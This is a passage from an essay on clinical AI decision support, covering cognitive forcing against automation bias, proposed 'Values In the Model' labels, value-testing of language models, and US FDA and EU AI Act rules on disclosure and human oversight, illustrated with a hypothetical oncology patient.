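Cognitive forcing interrupts a person's quick response so that she has to reason about the problem. A tool might withhold its advice until the doctor records her own answer, or ask her to give reasons for accepting the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where the methods include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis becomes final, and a rule that the doctor must first name an alternative.

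In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions less than people who saw ordinary explanations. *AI Watchdog* also concludes that forcing people to reflect works more reliably than explanations in tasks with a single decision. But it cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three ways of forcing them to reflect failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. These methods failed particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the most help.

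Deciding first doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice either. The physicians who used CORA had all recorded an answer beforehand, but when CORA was wrong, they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar lapses among five junior specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI system's suggestions. On one group of cases, their accuracy varied widely when they worked alone, but all five scored between 46.7% and 50% with the AI.

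Asking doctors to form their own view first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. But Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own view. The best order probably depends on how often the tool is right and how firmly doctors hold their first opinions.

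Forcing also takes time and effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that stricter versions improved decisions but were less pleasant to use, and warns that too much interruption can make performance worse. Suppose a doctor receives 40 recommendations a day, two of them wrong, and spends 30 seconds recording her own answer before each one, or 20 minutes in total. If forcing reduces the share of wrong recommendations she accepts from 50% to 30%, it prevents 0.4 errors a day, or one for every 50 minutes of her time. That time would be well spent if the errors were fatal overdoses, but not if they were unnecessary blood tests. A hospital could save time by using forcing only for serious decisions, but someone would have to decide which ones are serious.

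### Reflection on a choice with no right answer

Cognitive forcing suits moral choices better than accuracy cues do, because it can prompt clinicians for reasons without depending on a correct answer. Before the message about Mrs Pruitt appears, the software could prompt her oncologist to record whether she plans to discuss goals of care at this visit, and why. If the oncologist writes "not until after the wedding, at the patient's request", she has weighed at least one competing value, and a colleague who reads the record can ask whether Mrs Pruitt still wants to wait.

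But a doctor who has just written down a respectable reason for waiting may also find it harder to change her mind later. This may be one reason the oncologists who revised their forecasts kept their plans.

A second prompt, after the advice, could have the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) describes forcing as a way to make people account for overlooked evidence, competing hypotheses and opposing ideas. The prompt could require the oncologist to write what a colleague who disagreed with her would say, while leaving her free to keep her decision. Researchers could judge such a prompt by whether doctors' reasons became more specific to the patient and took more of the competing values into account. The number of doctors who changed their decisions would be a poor measure, since a doctor can reflect carefully and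 keep the same plan.

The wording of a prompt can imply a value judgement. "Why are you not having this conversation today?" makes doctors justify waiting, while "What has the patient asked to know?" directs them to the patient's wishes. A hospital that used only the first question would probably get more conversations, but its doctors would not necessarily reflect more.

Asking a doctor for her reasons can also lead her to protect herself by writing whatever is easiest to defend, if she expects a reviewer to read her answer. A hospital could keep her first answer private so that she can be honest, but then nobody else could use it to question her decision.

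## Disclosing a tool's values through labels and legal rules

Mrs Pruitt's oncologist can write down all her own reasons and still not know that the hospital set its alert threshold at 40%, or why. In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues propose that software come with this kind of information on a "Values In the Model" label, which Basu likens to the nutrition label on food.

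### What the label would disclose

According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a HealthManagement.org summary of the proposal, the developer would provide part of the label. It would state whether it designed the system to advise from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital trying to maximise its income, and whether it trained the system to recommend more treatment. The rest would come from tests. Clinicians, patients, insurers, hospital managers, ethicists and others would choose between options in a large library of cases in which values conflict, and testers would put the same cases to the AI system. The label would compare the system's choices with each group's majority choice, so a hospital could learn that a system tends to choose as insurers do when insurers and patients disagree.

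One of the proposal's examples shows why the developer's statement matters. A 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A tool shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, which could rule out a rare but serious cause and would also earn the hospital money. A tool tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so someone who saw only one would not find it suspicious.

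But the doctor can't judge whether the advice is good just from knowing who shaped it. Guidelines generally discourage early scans for back pain without warning signs, so the insurer's tool may well be right here. A doctor who discounted its advice because of the label might order a scan the patient didn't need.

The developer's statement is also useful only if it is honest, and a company that trained its system to increase revenue has little reason to admit that. Testing provides a check on the statement, as long as the testers use the system exactly as the hospital runs it. As Kohane's growth hormone example suggests, test results for the model alone would not cover a version with an insurer's instructions added.

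The proposal's other main example involves no obvious financial motive. A young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia. She refuses oral supplements and has not eaten more over the past 24 hours, though her weight has been stable since admission. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% emphasised the duty to protect her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Answers from fourteen language models also varied, from forced feeding to respecting her refusal or watching and waiting, and some mentioned liability.

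A developer probably could not predict how its model would handle this case, so testing is the only way to find out. If the model recommended the tube, the developer could truthfully write on the label that it agrees with most clinicians, but readers would not guess that 47% of them disagreed. If clinicians split 53 to 47 on each of 100 cases, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%, although the average clinician would disagree with it on 47 of them. Printing the split beside the score would make this disagreement clear.

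The terms "autonomy" and "harm" also leave out part of the disagreement. Anorexia can distort how a patient thinks about food. If she refuses treatment, one doctor may override her because he doubts that her refusal is an autonomous choice, and another because he thinks her survival matters more than her choice. Under the label, both doctors would count as putting harm prevention first.

The proposal separates decisions that reflect a payment model from decisions made on behalf of one patient. The distinction is useful, but the same recommendation can fall into both categories. If an insurer pays Mrs Pruitt's hospital a fixed sum for each patient, the hospital saves money when she stops chemotherapy, and stopping may also be what she wants. The table gives an example label for the hospital's message, with invented entries.

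| Item | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Death within six months; pain and time at home play no part | Developer |
| Alert threshold | 40%, which accepts up to three premature conversations for every two timely ones | Hospital |
| Payment | A fixed sum per patient | Hospital |
| Behaviour in tests | Recommended a conversation in 17 of 20 cases in which the patient had asked to wait | Testers |

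The last entry would probably help the oncologist most, because she would learn from it that the software usually recommends a conversation even when the patient has asked for a delay.

### How much the tests can establish

According to Basu, the label's proposers concluded that nobody had yet built the benchmarks needed to fill it in, and that no existing organisation had the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The 50 dilemmas in the audit by Chandak and colleagues are a start on those benchmarks. Some of the same people worked on both projects, including Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the audit and, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, led the label paper.

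Industry has also supported this work. OpenAI paid for part of the audit, though one of its models was among the furthest from the physicians. According to the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business supported a September 2025 conference that worked on a framework for testing the values of clinical AI. Companies that sell AI to hospitals have a stake in how a label describes their products, so whoever runs the tests would need to be independent of them.

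The audit shows that a simple label could be unreliable. Retagging the cases changed the highest-ranked value for half of the models, so an entry such as "puts beneficence first" might depend on who did the tagging. Chandak and colleagues also simulated tagging mistakes by randomly resetting tags to neutral. Resetting 5% of the tags changed the shares in a value profile by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and resetting 30% changed them by 7.5 points. For two of the 12 models and 14 of the 25 physicians, the choices in 50 cases could not rule out equal weights for all four values, so there would be no sound basis for ranking the values on those two models' labels.

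The models' distances from the physician panel were more stable under the new tags, so a label can more safely say "Its priorities differ from those of 25 US physicians" than give a ranking. The meaning of that entry still depends on who the physicians are. Harvard Magazine reports that Kohane has a project to test models against the decisions of communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and that he thinks developers should adjust models to local values. Testers could also avoid the tags by reporting choices directly, as in the last row of the invented label.

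Basu concludes that each clinical field would need its own label. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice 4 out of 5 on Basu's heart case and 3 on the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its advice 2 on both. Basu may be right, but with one case per field and one answer per case, the difference could just as easily come from the two patients. The physicians in the audit each spent about an hour on 50 cases, so a proper test with panels of 25 physicians in each of ten specialties would take about 250 hours of their time.

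Testers could reuse the physicians' answers for a while, but they would have to retest the models with every update, since a model's priorities can change between versions. They would also have to keep replacing the cases, because any widely used set will eventually end up in the text used to train models, and a model may then do well on those cases while giving different advice on new ones. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* mentions a proposed logging system, MEDLOG, that would record what AI systems do in real care, along with the clinical context. A hospital could use these logs to check whether a system behaves on its wards as it did in the tests.

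### What a clinician might do with a label

No one seems to have published a trial of value labels with clinicians. The closest test is one of the prompts in Basu's pilot, which told GPT-5.2 to rate its own default values before advising on the heart case. The self-rating made little difference to the model's advice, and the pilot did not test how a label affects doctors.

A doctor might ignore the label, as some intensive care doctors apparently ignored the explanations beside a recommended dose, or she might defer to it. Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer usually gave up their own correct answer, and a label entry such as "agrees with most patients in 90% of cases" could be just as reassuring. The oncologist might then ask Mrs Pruitt fewer questions about what she wants, although the tool's agreement with most patients is weak evidence that it agrees with her.

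Researchers could test this by giving physicians the same dilemmas and advice with an accurate label, a label from a different model, or no label. If the mismatched label reassured physicians as much as the accurate one, the physicians would be responding more to the presence of a label than to its content. Researchers should also record what physicians ask about the patient, because a useful label would prompt questions even when it changed no decisions.

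Until somebody runs such a trial, the label seems better suited to software buyers than to users. A hospital committee can read it once, question the developer, and choose a different product or threshold, whereas an oncologist who sees it beside every message will probably stop reading it within a week.

### Thresholds, opposing arguments and panels of models

Disclosing a tool's value judgement does not change that judgement. The hospital could instead let clinicians adjust the threshold for each patient, which would meet the concern of Birch and colleagues. The oncologist might choose 50% for Mrs Pruitt and 25% for a patient who would accept up to three premature conversations for each timely one.

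This would be a lot of work for a busy doctor, who would have to find out how each patient feels about hearing bad news too early or too late. That is much of the conversation the alert is supposed to prompt. A hospital could make it easier by offering three settings in plain words, such as "would rather hear early", and recording when the patient last confirmed the choice. Most doctors would probably still leave the default alone, and a tired one could raise every threshold just to stop the alerts.

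Language models have no such dial. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment in which Kohane tried to steer three of them with examples of his own decisions. He made choices about 200 pairs of simulated patients, such as whom to see first, and compared the models' choices with his. The models agreed with him less when the cases were complex, especially when both patients were acutely ill. After he gave them some of his decisions as a guide, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his, but Claude's moved further away and became less consistent with its own earlier answers. Those models are old and Kohane was the only judge, but Chandak and colleagues cite newer evidence that models are hard to steer towards different values.

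Software could also present the best case for each choice and recommend neither. For Mrs Pruitt, one argument might be that telling her today would let her refuse a toxic drug, and the other that waiting would respect a request she made only weeks ago. The oncologist would see the conflict without having to interpret a profile, but she would have to read both arguments and weigh them herself, which could take several minutes. One argument might also be better than the other. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models' explanations give more space to the values behind the option they recommend, so it would be safer to have a model write each argument separately.

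A quicker version would show what the advice would be if the patient wanted the opposite. Basu prompted GPT-5.2 to explain this after each recommendation on the heart case. Its aggressiveness scores then shifted by an average of a quarter of a point more on the five-point scale, but no more often in the right direction. The comparison could still help the doctor. If a model would recommend a conversation today whether Mrs Pruitt had asked to wait or asked to know everything, then her request had little to do with the advice. Running the case again with her wishes reversed would be better than relying on the model's account of what it would do, which may be wrong. The oncologist could read the result in a few seconds, and it would be about her own patient. Of the remedies here, this seems the best use of her time, though nobody appears to have tested it with clinicians.

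Hospitals could also consult several models. If the models split nine to five on the feeding tube, the tally would quickly show the doctor that the question is contested. Software that reported only the majority's choice would hide that disagreement. Unanimity would mean less than it seems to, because the audited models all gave autonomy less weight than the physician panel did.

There is also no neutral way to choose the panel. Chandak and colleagues point out that deciding which models to include, how many, and how to weight their votes requires value judgments, and that every added model increases cost and delay. Suppose three models favour talking to Mrs Pruitt today and two favour waiting. If the hospital added two more models that favoured waiting, the panel would recommend waiting by four votes to three, although nothing about her had changed.

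### What US rules require developers to show

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts decision support that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance, which the FDA issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, is not legally binding.

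To qualify for the exemption, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, so programs that read mammograms remain devices. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies, and support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

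This last criterion addresses deference directly. According to CITI Program, which provides research ethics and compliance training, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the algorithm was built and validated, whether the data represent the intended patients, the known limitations, and the patient-specific factors behind an output. The law firm Frier Levitt gives a similar but shorter list. These items concern data, performance and proper use. A developer could apparently cover all of them for the hospital's software without explaining why it predicts death instead of pain, or why the message appears at 40%.

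The wording of the criterion could also be read more broadly, so that "basis" includes the threshold. The recommendation to talk to Mrs Pruitt depends on the threshold as much as on her blood tests, and her oncologist cannot properly review it without knowing both.

The guidance also affects how many options a tool presents. Software that produces one specific treatment output normally fails the criterion about supporting decisions, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A developer who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason either to list several options or to claim that only one is appropriate. In Mrs Pruitt's case, a developer who called more chemotherapy the only appropriate treatment would have made a value judgement for her and presented it as a clinical fact. One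 of the FDA's examples, a program that plans treatment for cognitive impairment, takes patient preferences as an input, but a program can do this without disclosing how much weight it gives them.

The FDA warns that automation bias leads clinicians to rely too much on software, particularly when time is short, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The agency will now consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, the National Law Review reports. CITI Program says software for critical, urgent decisions generally fails this test because clinicians lack the time to do that review. The same reasoning could apply to the oncologist's ordinary clinic. Her decision about Mrs Pruitt can wait a day, but if she has twenty patients to see before lunch, she may have no more time to review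 the message than a doctor in an emergency.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule, HTI-1 of 2024, has required companies with certified electronic health record systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply. These include who funded the tool's development, what its output represents, its intended role in decisions, what data the developer used, how the developer tried to make it fair, and how well it performed. In December 2025 the health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements. The proposal has no effect until the department makes it final, so a hospital that relies on the disclosures should check whether it has done so.

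This rule comes closer to covering values than the FDA's list. If it had applied to the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could have looked up the output and learned that it was a forecast of cost. A developer's account of how it pursued fairness also discloses a value judgment. But the rule does not require developers to explain how they weighed missed cases against false alarms, or how a tool responds when a patient's wishes conflict with her welfare. Doctors also benefit from these disclosures only if they open the page.

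### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial even though they had all taken a course on judging a language model's answers.

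These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed individually in the Act, such as emergency patient triage. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Most high-risk decision support will probably fall under the later date.

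Article 14 does not require anyone to tell clinicians which values a system favours. The instructions that companies must give hospitals cover a system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. The Act comes closest to requiring value disclosure in its annex on technical documentation, which makes companies record their main design choices, the assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". For the cost-based score, an accurate entry under that last item would have been "predicted spending". Companies prepare this documentation for regulators and the bodies that assess their products, so clinicians would not normally see it. But a hospital could ask for that entry before signing a contract, whatever the law requires by then, and pass it on to the doctors who will receive the messages.
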